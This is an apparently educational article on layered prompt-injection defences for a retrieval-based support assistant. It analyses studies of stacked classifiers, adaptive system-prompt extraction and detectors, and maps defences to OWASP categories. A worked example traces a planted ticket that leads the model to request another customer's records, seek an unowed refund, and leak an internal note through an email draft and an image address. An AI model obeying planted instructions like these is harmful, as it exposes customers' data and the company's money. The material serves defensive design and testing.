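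Finding a marker does not prove an attack. If an employee asks the assistant to quote an internal note in full, the model may copy the marker too, which is harmless if the employee is allowed to read the note. A marker in an email to a customer is a leak, whatever caused it.

Markers have the same weakness as exact matching. A model that summarises a note will probably leave out a meaningless string, and an encoded marker will not match. Markers can also miss a leak of only part of a note. If a note has 20 chunks and only one contains the marker, a leak of one random chunk has a 5% chance of triggering the alarm. The indexing program can avoid this by adding the marker to every chunk, which makes the context slightly longer.

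A decoy customer record is more likely to remain in a summary, because its contents look valuable. The record can include an email address that the company controls and uses nowhere else. A message to that address suggests that someone has obtained the record, even if the attacker received it in another language or format.

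## How much protection stacked defences add

The support assistant's developers might mark retrieved text, scan it with a classifier, restrict the tools and filter the output. Each layer lets some attacks through, so how well they work together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Several studies from 2026 measured this, with mixed results.

### Multiplying miss rates

A layer's miss rate *m* is the share of attacks it fails to stop. If *n* layers fail independently of each other, the probability that an attack gets past all of them is

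P = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

Darapaneni and colleagues give an example with invented figures. A user types an injection, which the model refuses 60% of the time. An input classifier stops 70% of such attacks and an output filter stops 50%, so the share that gets through is

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6%

A layer that an attack never passes through has a miss rate of 1, so it adds no protection against that attack. In the same example, the input classifier reads only the user's question, so it does little to stop instructions planted in a document. The model alone lets 80% of these instructions through, and all three layers together still let through 42%. Moving the reading of documents to a separate model without permissions reduces this to 4.2%. A user who asks for documents they aren't allowed to read gets past the first three layers every time, because none of them checks permissions. A five-layer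 stack can therefore have only one layer that works against a particular attack.

### Attacks that several layers miss

Real layers often miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses:

P = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. With a correlation of 1, 10% do, so the second layer adds no protection.

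Defence layers that share a flaw can miss the same attacks. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that two classifiers built on the same family of models tend to misclassify the same text, and that two classifiers trained on English may both fail on Telugu written in Latin letters.

They can also be correlated simply because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose four-fifths of attacks are crude and each layer misses 2% of them, while the rest are subtle and each layer misses 42%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers judge every attack independently, the share that gets past both is

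0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² ≈ 3.6%

This is more than three times what the simple product predicts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defence layers against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests. The average correlation among the six weaker layers was 0.585. It fell to 0.171 once they accounted for how easily each request succeeded with no defence, so most of the correlation came from differences between the requests.

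Of the seven layers, a classifier that checked both prompts and answers provided nearly all the protection, cutting the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. One other layer cut it to 65%, and the remaining five made no measurable difference. When the researchers switched to another kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, the classifier let 19% through. They tested jailbreaks on an old open model, not planted documents, so the exact rates will not carry over to a RAG application. But a developer with a similar stack could easily overestimate how many of its layers add protection.

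### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

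Anyone with an account can file tickets with the support assistant, so even a 1% success rate offers little protection against a patient attacker.

Real attempts are not independent. In the Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The formula therefore predicts a success rate of about 3% after fifteen attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%, probably because variations on a failed attack often fail too. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

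### Three layers on a customer-support chatbot

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three layers, so its results can be used to check the multiplication rule. The chatbot answered from 500 product documents and FAQs. The first layer screened the user's question with fixed patterns and a classifier. The second tagged each part of the context with its source and scanned retrieved chunks for known attack phrases. The third checked the answer for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's role. The results are averages over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all of which are now old.

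Without any defence, 71.4% of attacks succeeded. Input screening alone left 44.2%, or 0.619 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The corresponding fractions for the context and output layers were 0.725 and 0.541. If the layers failed independently, the success rate against all three would be

71.4% × 0.619 × 0.725 × 0.541 ≈ 17.3%

False positives combine differently, because a harmless question gets through only if every layer passes it. If *f* is each layer's false positive rate and the layers err independently, the combined rate is

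1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)(1 − *f*₃)

| Layers | Attack success | Predicted | False positives | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | 0.0% | – |
| Input | 44.2% | – | 5.1% | – |
| Context | 51.8% | – | 1.3% | – |
| Output | 38.6% | – | 6.7% | – |
| Input and context | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Context and output | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
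| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% | 12.6% |

Every added layer reduced the attack success rate. The input and context layers together blocked almost exactly as many attacks as they would if each layer failed independently. The input and output layers blocked slightly fewer than this prediction, and the other two combinations blocked more. A combination can beat the prediction if its layers specialise in different attacks. But one would expect this most from the input and context layers, which roughly matched it, since only the context layer examines retrieved documents. With 284 attacks in the test set, differences of two or three points may also be due to chance.

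In Ahmed and colleagues' results, the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects, although they claim it is larger. The single layers reduced attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, a total of 79.6, while the full stack reduced it by 60.1. No stack could have exceeded that total, because only 71.4% of the attacks worked to begin with.

The full stack's reported false positive rate of 4.8% is also implausibly low. No layer can unblock a question that another has wrongly blocked, so the full stack should block at least the 5.1% of harmless questions that input screening blocks alone, and at least the 7.4% that the context and output layers block together. The true rate is probably between 7.4% and 12.5%, the sum of those two figures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low rate to the context layer, which they say lets fewer injections reach the output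 check. But they measured false positives only on harmless questions, which contained no injections to remove.

The attack counts do not add up either. The three sources supplied 2,240 attacks (612, 188 and 1,440), but the breakdown by category totals 2,840. The researchers also tested each attack as a single message, yet classified five of the 32 successful attacks as building up over several messages.

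The output layer and the scoring used some of the same tests. The layer blocked an answer if its similarity to the system prompt reached 0.85, and the scorer counted a leak at the same threshold. Both used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to detect harmful content. If a leak was reworded enough to get past the filter, the scorer could miss it too, which would make the output layer look more effective than it was.

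The attacks were also fixed in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew the patterns and thresholds could design attacks to evade them. The researchers paraphrased each original attack twice before splitting the collection into training and test sets. They describe no step to keep paraphrases of the same attack in the same set, so the classifier may have trained on near-copies of the test attacks. The study is reasonable evidence that three layers stop more ordinary attacks than one does, but developers should not plan on the 11.3% rate.

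### An attacker that learns

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used an adaptive attack against a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters off. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They put three secrets in the chatbot's system prompt, and a second copy of the model tried to extract them, sending ten attacks per round. After each round it revised the most successful attacks, used information from the chatbot's replies, and tried some new strategies.

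Code scored each reply, adding 0.30 for every secret it revealed, 0.10 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each run of at least seven words copied from the system prompt. The team considered a defence broken when a reply scored 0.9, the value of all three secrets.

| Defence | Round in which it broke | Attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
| Input patterns plus a classifier | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
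| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Priority labels on instructions | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 | 2,770 |
| All five together | Did not break in 500 rounds | – |
| Output filter alone | Did not break in 500 rounds | – |
| All five plus the output filter | Did not break in 500 rounds | – |

The ninth configuration had no defence and broke almost immediately. The single defences looked much stronger in short tests than in longer ones. The one that put security rules before and after the user's text leaked something in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds, but 3.8% over 277 rounds. Scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round, so a developer who stopped testing early would have had little warning.

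Stacked without the output filter, the five defences leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the highest score was 0.10, so none of those replies contained a complete secret. Used alone, each of the five had leaked its secrets within 2,770 attacks. This is good evidence that stacking defences that rely on the model helps, even against an adaptive attack. However, it comes from one run, and the individual defences broke suddenly, so the stack might also have failed if the run had continued.

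The output filter blocked any reply containing verbatim text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, spread over six runs of 5,000. Six such runs would make 30,000 attacks, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

The scoring also detected only verbatim leaks. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, the filter would have passed the reply and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. It also weakened the attack, because the attacking model used the scores to decide which attacks to develop. An attack that extracted an encoded secret would have scored zero, so the scores would not have steered the model towards it. The test therefore does not show that the filter would stop someone who could recognise an encoded password.

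The setting also made filtering easier, because a system prompt is short and its secrets are known in advance. The support assistant's confidential data is spread over thousands of tickets and customer records, and the assistant has to share much of it with the people entitled to see it. Users typed all the attacks, so the results provide little evidence about defences against planted documents.

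### More detectors

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) used his own open-source toolkit to test what happens when attackers adapt to one detector in a larger stack. One detector compares text with known attacks, allowing for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after Munirathinam replaced the telltale words with synonyms missing from its list. Another, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, caught all 20 attacks hidden in longer text but none of 20 short ones, because it ignores anything under 100 tokens.

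The full set of 34 detectors caught all 20 short attacks. Without its main language-model classifier, it still caught 14. So when an attacker targets only one detector, others can still catch the attack. A determined attacker would adapt the attacks to the whole stack, which Munirathinam did not do.

The stack did worse on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained instructions written in the same tone as the surrounding text. With the language-model classifier off, it caught 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. The style detector, which was part of the stack, caught none when run alone and flagged two harmless documents, so it appears to have caused both of the stack's false alarms without adding any detections. A developer can find a layer that adds only false alarms only by switching off each layer in turn.

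A detector's value also depends on the text it screens. In one collection, adding the synonym detector to the basic patterns raised the number of attacks caught from one to 14 out of 60, with no new false alarms. In a collection of 339 harmless texts that use words common in attacks, it raised the number of false alarms from three (0.9%) to 13 (3.8%).

### What stacking costs

Adding layers usually increases false positives. Tests of single layers can underestimate the total, because some layers change the prompt or how the model responds and can therefore interact. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's jailbreak tests, the stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% expected from the rates for single layers. These prompts resembled harmful requests, and the rate for ordinary questions would be much lower.

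A defence can also harm a RAG application by removing useful text, even when it doesn't block the answer. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured this in an assistant that stores facts from conversations and retrieves them by similarity, much as a RAG application retrieves chunks. He tested four defences, using only harmless conversations. Two were simple rules that never blocked anything. The third asked a model to screen each message before the assistant stored it, and the fourth asked a model whether to trust each memory the assistant retrieved.

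This last defence dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged. But the assistant retrieved ten memories per question, so if the drops were independent, the share of questions losing at least one would be

1 − 0.978¹⁰ ≈ 20%

The measured share was 14.9%, because the drops were concentrated on certain questions. In the full stack it was 8.0%. A reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories and found good reason to drop only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases.

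Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any of the defences, but the tests could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. Running all four defences together used 4.5% more tokens. False positives can be much more damaging when an agent has to complete a task. Bhowmik cites a test on AgentDojo in which a detector's mistakes cut the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

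Delay is a smaller concern. Ahmed and colleagues' three layers added a median of 61.2 milliseconds, while the model takes 300 to 2,000 milliseconds to answer. They measured this with one request at a time, and many simultaneous users would increase the delay. Defences that call a large model for every chunk would take longer.

### Another classifier or a fixed rule

Developers whose application already has a good classifier can add a second classifier or a deterministic rule. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared these options on 560 dangerous agent actions, using four language models as judges and 174 text patterns as deterministic rules. The patterns look for signs of danger in an action's text, though, which is weaker protection than removing a permission.

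Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. The patterns alone missed 13.4%. Combined with one of these judges, they would have missed 1.4% if their misses were independent, and they actually missed 1.3%.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

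*n* = ln(P) / ln(*g*)

Here P is the share of actions that the whole stack misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges,

*n* = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

The second judge added about a third as much protection as an independent layer would have. The patterns and one judge together gave about as much protection as two independent layers. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

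Yang also took each possible group of three judges and added either the fourth judge or the patterns. Summed over the four groups, the patterns caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, compared with 22 for the fourth judge. These totals count a referral to a person as a miss, and they change to 31 and 21 if a referral counts as a catch.

A more accurate layer did not always improve the stack. Extra patterns for cloud services reduced the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that the groups of judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions by itself, but caught nine that the groups of judges had missed. Developers should choose a layer by what it adds to the existing stack rather than by its score when tested alone.

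The patterns missed 52.9% of actions in a mostly cloud-related set that the basic rules were not written for. Yang did not use adaptive attacks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write attacks that avoid them. The study found no sign that the patterns and judges failed together, but it was too small to establish that their failures were independent.

A limit on permissions is harder to write around, because it does not depend on wording. Suppose 60% of the malicious tickets sent to the support assistant try to steal other customers' records and 40% try to obtain false refunds. The existing layers let 3% of both through. A second classifier that independently stops half of the rest would reduce the overall success rate to 1.5%. Restricting each session to the customer whose case is open would stop the thefts, as long as the code has no gaps, but would do nothing about refunds. The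 overall rate would be

0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.2%

The two options look almost equally good in a test with one attempt per attack. After 100 independent attempts at theft, however, an attacker facing the second classifier would have succeeded with a probability of

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

With the session limit, the probability would still be zero. The attacker could then switch to refunds, where the success rate is 3%, so the overall rate would return to 3% even though the customer records were safe. Developers should therefore measure the success rate separately for each attacker goal.

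## Matching defences to OWASP categories in one worked application

Limiting which records a session can open protects customer data but does not prevent false refunds. The support assistant's developers therefore need to know which harms each defence covers and what an attacker gains if that defence fails.

Suppose the finished assistant handles one customer's case per session. Ordinary code takes the email address from the customer's account and the refund amount and card from the order record. Refunds of up to $20 run automatically, with a limit of one per order and $500 a day in total. Larger refunds need staff approval, and staff read every email before sending it. Data-flow labels block an email if the context contains anything the customer is not allowed to read. Once the model has read a ticket, the labels also block unapproved refunds above $20.

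In the table, "prevents" means ordinary code blocks the harm on the route the defence covers. "Limits" means the defence makes the harm less likely or smaller, and "detects" means it only lets staff find out about the harm.

| Defence | Prompt injection | Disclosure | Excessive agency | Poisoning | Hidden context | Vectors | Output handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Limits | – | – | Limits | – | – | – |
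| Marked text and a resistant model | Limits | – | – | Limits | Limits | – | – |
| Ticket search for the open case's customer only | Limits | Prevents | – | Limits | – | Prevents | – |
| Document permissions in the search | – | Prevents | – | – | – | Prevents | – |
| Account credential for the open case only | – | Prevents | Prevents | – | – | – | – |
| Recipient, amount and card set by code | – | Limits | Prevents | – | Limits | – | Prevents |
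| Data-flow labels | – | Prevents | Prevents | Limits | – | – | – |
| Staff approval | – | Limits | Limits | – | Limits | – | – |
| Refund caps | – | – | Limits | – | – | – | – |
| Link and image filter, with a content security policy | – | Prevents | – | – | Prevents | – | Prevents |
| No secrets in the index or instructions | – | Prevents | – | – | Limits | Limits | – |
| Logs and alerts | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |

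Some of these entries are debatable. The prompt injection column covers only whether the model reads and follows planted instructions. Following OWASP's advice to plan for a model that has been fooled would add the account credential and most other rows. But the column would then no longer show that none of these defences prevents the injection itself.

Setting the recipient in code limits disclosure but doesn't prevent it, because the customer on the case may be the attacker. The same defence appears under output handling because a tool's arguments are also model output. The entries under vectors address searches that cross customer boundaries, but not someone stealing the vectors and reconstructing the text.

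Data-flow labels have no entry under hidden context, although they track who may read what. The developer's instructions are part of every context. If only developers were allowed to read them, the permitted readers of any answer would be

{developers} ∩ {staff, customer} = ∅

and the assistant could not show its answers to anyone. Developers therefore have to label the instructions as public and keep secrets out of them.

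### One ticket through every layer

The attacker is a customer who has bought four $20 licences in one order. They file a ticket containing planted instructions meant to obtain another customer's account records and an $80 refund the attacker is not owed. A trainee opens the case and asks the assistant to deal with it.

The injection classifier lets the ticket through because it resembles an ordinary complaint. The application stores it with the attacker's customer number and a label showing that an outsider wrote it. When the trainee asks for help, the search returns the ticket, a page from the manual and an internal note about an unannounced fault that the trainee is allowed to read. Document permissions exclude a manager's note about a price rise from the results. The application's code marks the ticket as untrusted text, but the model follows the planted instructions anyway.

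The model first requests the other customer's account. The session's credential covers only the attacker's account, so the database rejects the request, and the log records the rejection. The model never receives the other customer's records, so no later layer has to stop them from leaking.

Next, the model requests a refund for the whole order. Code fills in the amount, $80, and the card used for the purchase. The trainee may refund up to $100, so the payment system's permission check does not stop the refund. However, the amount is above $20, so the system waits for the trainee's approval. The trainee sees the amount, the order and the card, checks whether the licences are in use, and refuses.

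The trainee could easily approve the refund instead if the attacker claims that the licences never worked and the records do not settle the matter, just as they might if the customer had telephoned. The attacker could also have asked for a refund on one licence, and the payment system would have paid that $20 without anyone's approval. The company accepts this loss so that small refunds are quick.

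The model also drafts an email to the attacker that quotes the internal note. The labels block it because the attacker is not allowed to read the note. They would also block a harmless reply if the note was in the context, so the trainee has to start again without the note or write the email by hand. Finally, the model puts the note in an image address in its answer, which would send the note out if the browser loaded the image. The filter removes the image, and the content security policy would have blocked it otherwise.

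### Removing one defence at a time

The next table shows the same attack with one defence removed at a time, still assuming that the classifier and the model have both been fooled.

| Missing defence | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Nothing, because the ticket had already passed it |
| Marked text and a resistant model | Nothing, because the model had already followed the ticket |
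| Limit on ticket search | The ticket can come up in the victim's own case, where the model can read the victim's records, but it still cannot send them to the attacker |
| Document permissions | Nothing, though the trainee can now read managers' notes |
| Limit on the account credential | The model can read any customer's records, and only the labels and the trainee keep them out of the email |
| Recipient, amount and card set by code | Refunds of up to $20 can go to any card |
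| Data-flow labels | The internal note, unless the trainee notices it in the draft |
| Staff approval | Nothing, because the labels still block the $80 refund, along with honest ones |
| Refund caps | $80, in four automatic refunds of $20 |
| Link and image filter and the policy | The internal note, through an image |
| No secrets in the index or instructions | Nothing, unless another defence fails too |
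| Logs and alerts | Time, because nobody learns of the refused lookup |

Removing the classifier or the markings is harmless only because the attack had already got past them. They would still stop cruder tickets.

Removing the account credential does the most harm. The labels still work, but a developer who forgot to label the customer database would expose all of it, and an application with no labels would depend on a trainee reading every draft carefully. Removing the refund caps does less harm, but the harm is immediate. It also defeats staff approval, because the model can split one large refund into several that need no approval.

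Some defences look unnecessary only because another defence stops the same attack. The labels and staff approval each stop the $80 refund, so the money is released only if both are removed. Similarly, an attacker gains nothing if only the limit on ticket search is missing, but can steal the victim's records through an image if the display defences are missing too. Twelve defences make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs to test, and developers can start with the pairs that protect the same data or money.

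A single fault could also defeat several defences at once, even if each works as built. The ticket search, the account credential, the email address and the labels all rely on the customer number of the open case. Suppose the attacker fills in a profile that closely matches the victim's, and an overnight job that looks for duplicate accounts merges the two. The ticket search then covers both customers, the credential opens both sets of records, the labels mark the attacker as a permitted reader, and the email goes to whichever address the job kept. A trainee reading the draft would probably notice nothing odd, because the records would appear to belong to the customer on the case. A person should therefore confirm each merge before the assistant can use the combined account.

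Comparisons of this kind can give credit to the wrong defence. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, scanned four small test servers that stood in for language-model applications. The scans produced nine findings of sensitive information disclosure on the server without defences and none on a server with only spending and request-rate limits. The second server had no filter for confidential data, but its rate limit cut off the scanner's requests before the step that leaked data. A slower attacker might have succeeded, so developers should record whether each test attack failed and which check stopped it.

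### Testing each layer alone

A test that starts with a planted ticket may never reach the payment system, because the model might ignore the ticket. Developers should therefore test each layer as if all the earlier ones had failed. Test software can send the attacker's request to the deterministic layers without using the model.

| Layer | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | Store a harmless ticket for customer A, then search for its exact words in customer B's case | The ticket does not appear |
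| Account credential | Request customer B's account from customer A's session | The database refuses |
| Refund rules | Request four $20 refunds on one order | The payment system pays one and holds the others |
| Data-flow labels | Try to email an internal note, first word for word and then paraphrased | The application blocks both emails |
| Display | Show an answer containing an image from a test server, including while the answer is incomplete | The test server receives no request |
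| Staff approval | Occasionally submit a refund request that staff should refuse | Staff refuse at least the share that the company has set as its target |
| Whole application | Run a fixed set of ordinary cases | The assistant still completes them |

The last test is necessary because an assistant that refused everything would pass most of the others.

A single successful attack shows that a deterministic layer has a fault, and the developer can then repair the rule. For a model-reliant layer, the developer has to estimate the attack success rate, which takes many attempts. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of no success in *n* independent attempts would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so a developer needs about 300 attempts without a success to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. The result applies only to attacks like those in the test.

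Developers can also have people deliberately attack the application, which is called red teaming. OWASP's *Resources Library* has a red-teaming manual with eight phases, including planning, exploitation and impact assessment.

OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* warns that even a small change to the model, instructions, retrieval sources, tools, policies or thresholds can invalidate earlier results. It recommends versioning these parts together and retesting after any change. A new model mainly affects the layers that rely on it, while a new tool may add an exit route and a new data source may lack permission labels. The deterministic tests require few enough resources to run before every release.

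Some changes happen without the company's knowledge, such as when a supplier updates a hosted model. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend running a fixed set of tests against the live application on a schedule and comparing each stage's results with earlier ones.

### Logging the chunks behind each action

A payment log might show that the assistant refunded $20 in a trainee's session. To find out why, an investigator also needs to know which chunks the application had given the model. The application should give each session an identifier and record it with every search, tool call and approval. It should also log the chunks each search retrieves, with their versions and source labels.

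OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* lists what to record for each tool call, including the tool, its arguments, the caller's identity, the affected resource and whether a person approved the call. The log should also include the result of each policy check, and the assistant should not be able to change it.

In the worked attack, the refused account lookup is the best warning. It came just after the model read a customer's ticket, and the task didn't call for opening another customer's account. A trainee might cause the same refusal by mistyping a number, so one refusal may justify only a closer look. Several refusals after the same ticket would justify temporarily excluding that ticket from searches. OWASP AI Exchange advises containing an incident by revoking credentials, restricting tools or isolating the session, without relying on the agent to cooperate.

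The log can also help explain a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the trainee that a customer is owed a refund. Darapaneni and colleagues propose checking whether the retrieved chunks contained the information needed for a correct answer. They attribute the error to retrieval if the information was missing, and to the model if the information was there but the answer contradicted it. In a simulation with 600 wrong answers whose causes were known, this rule identified the cause 91% of the time. A planted ticket could complicate the diagnosis, because the model may accurately repeat false information from the ticket. The log would at least show which customer wrote it.

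A log records which chunks preceded an action, but not which one caused it. Rerunning the session without a suspicious chunk can provide evidence of the cause, although the model may behave differently each time. The model's written reasoning is not reliable evidence either, because it is output from the same model and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Monitoring also has limits that better analysis cannot remove. It may stop a second theft, but it cannot recall an email already sent. The application's log does not record requests made by other companies' servers, such as the background services in the ReLeak attack. Rate limits can give staff more time to react to attacks that need many attempts. OWASP AI Exchange calculates that an attack needing 10,000 attempts would take about a week at one attempt per minute. Rate limits do not help when a malicious ticket works the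 first time.

A complete log would also be a second store of customer data. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest keeping the structure of each session, such as which chunks it used, and replacing most of the text with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from the text. An investigator can use it to check whether a stored document has changed. The application would keep the full text only when a check blocked the output or sent it for review, or when the output became a record, for example because someone relied on it to make a decision.

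A hash is of little use if the original is gone. An attacker who can edit or delete a ticket after the theft can remove the evidence, so the company should keep old versions of text written by outsiders. It should also keep the basic log for longer than a planted ticket is likely to stay unread.

### What the categories leave out

OWASP's list ranks risks, so developers cannot use it to decide which defence to build first. OWASP AI Exchange describes the list as a quick way to raise awareness and says it is deliberately incomplete. For audits, the Exchange recommends a separate checklist, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, which has three levels of verification.

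Counting filled cells would be especially misleading. Logs and alerts have the fullest row in the first table, yet they prevent nothing. RAND, a US research organisation, lists one monitoring control against both prompt injection and denial of service, using an older edition of OWASP's numbering. If that control stops working, the company loses it for both risks. In the support assistant, nine defences have an entry under disclosure, but the faulty account merge would undermine four of them.

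An entry also does not show how well a defence works. Maiorano found that a filter for known attack phrases removed all jailbreak findings in the original tests. When a model rephrased the attacks, the share the filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for attempts to extract the system prompt. The test for excessive agency checked only whether the server's list of tools required a login. An assistant could pass it and still refund any amount to any logged-in user.

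The seven categories in the table also omit misinformation, which is probably where OWASP would put a false answer that leads the trainee to pay a refund by hand. Adding a column for it would remind developers that the worked attack can succeed in this way too.

OWASP AI Exchange also has a list organised by defence, with seven layers of protection against prompt injection. The first six entries each include the layer's main weakness, which makes the list more useful for design. For example, an agent limited to the user's own permissions often still has far broader access than the task requires. The seventh layer addresses this by granting only the rights needed at that moment, as the session's credential does.

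### When the agentic list applies

OWASP's separate list for agents becomes relevant once a model can trigger actions that nobody approves individually, which is how OWASP AI Exchange defines an agentic system. The Exchange treats agency as a matter of degree, since some systems only perform actions while others also plan, run in loops or work without any human involvement. By this definition, the automatic $20 refunds make the support assistant agentic, while a version that only answered questions from the manuals would not be.

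For the same attack, the agentic list separates problems that the main list groups under excessive agency. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file EchoLeak under agent goal hijack, which would also cover the planted ticket. The false refund would be tool misuse, because the attacker uses a legitimate tool for a harmful purpose. If the account lookup ran under a shared login, that would be identity and privilege abuse.

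For the support assistant, the most useful addition is human-agent trust exploitation, in which people approve something harmful because they trust the agent's explanation. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a finance employee who approves a fraudulent supplier payment because an assistant wrongly reports that it meets company policy. The trainee who decides on the $80 refund faces the same risk. Developers who use only the main list might count staff approval as a defence without testing whether an attacker can influence the approver.

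The categories for insecure communication between agents and for cascading failures would become important if the assistant passed refunds to a finance agent.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those from NIST (the US standards institute) and ISO (the international standards body), so a company that already follows other security standards does not have to start again. The support company could look up excessive agency, find the related controls in a standard it already follows, and check whether anyone has applied them to the refund tool. It has to check the actual configuration, because an audit could list both a shared login and a credential for a single case as access control. Only the single-case credential would have stopped the worked attack from reaching another customer's records.
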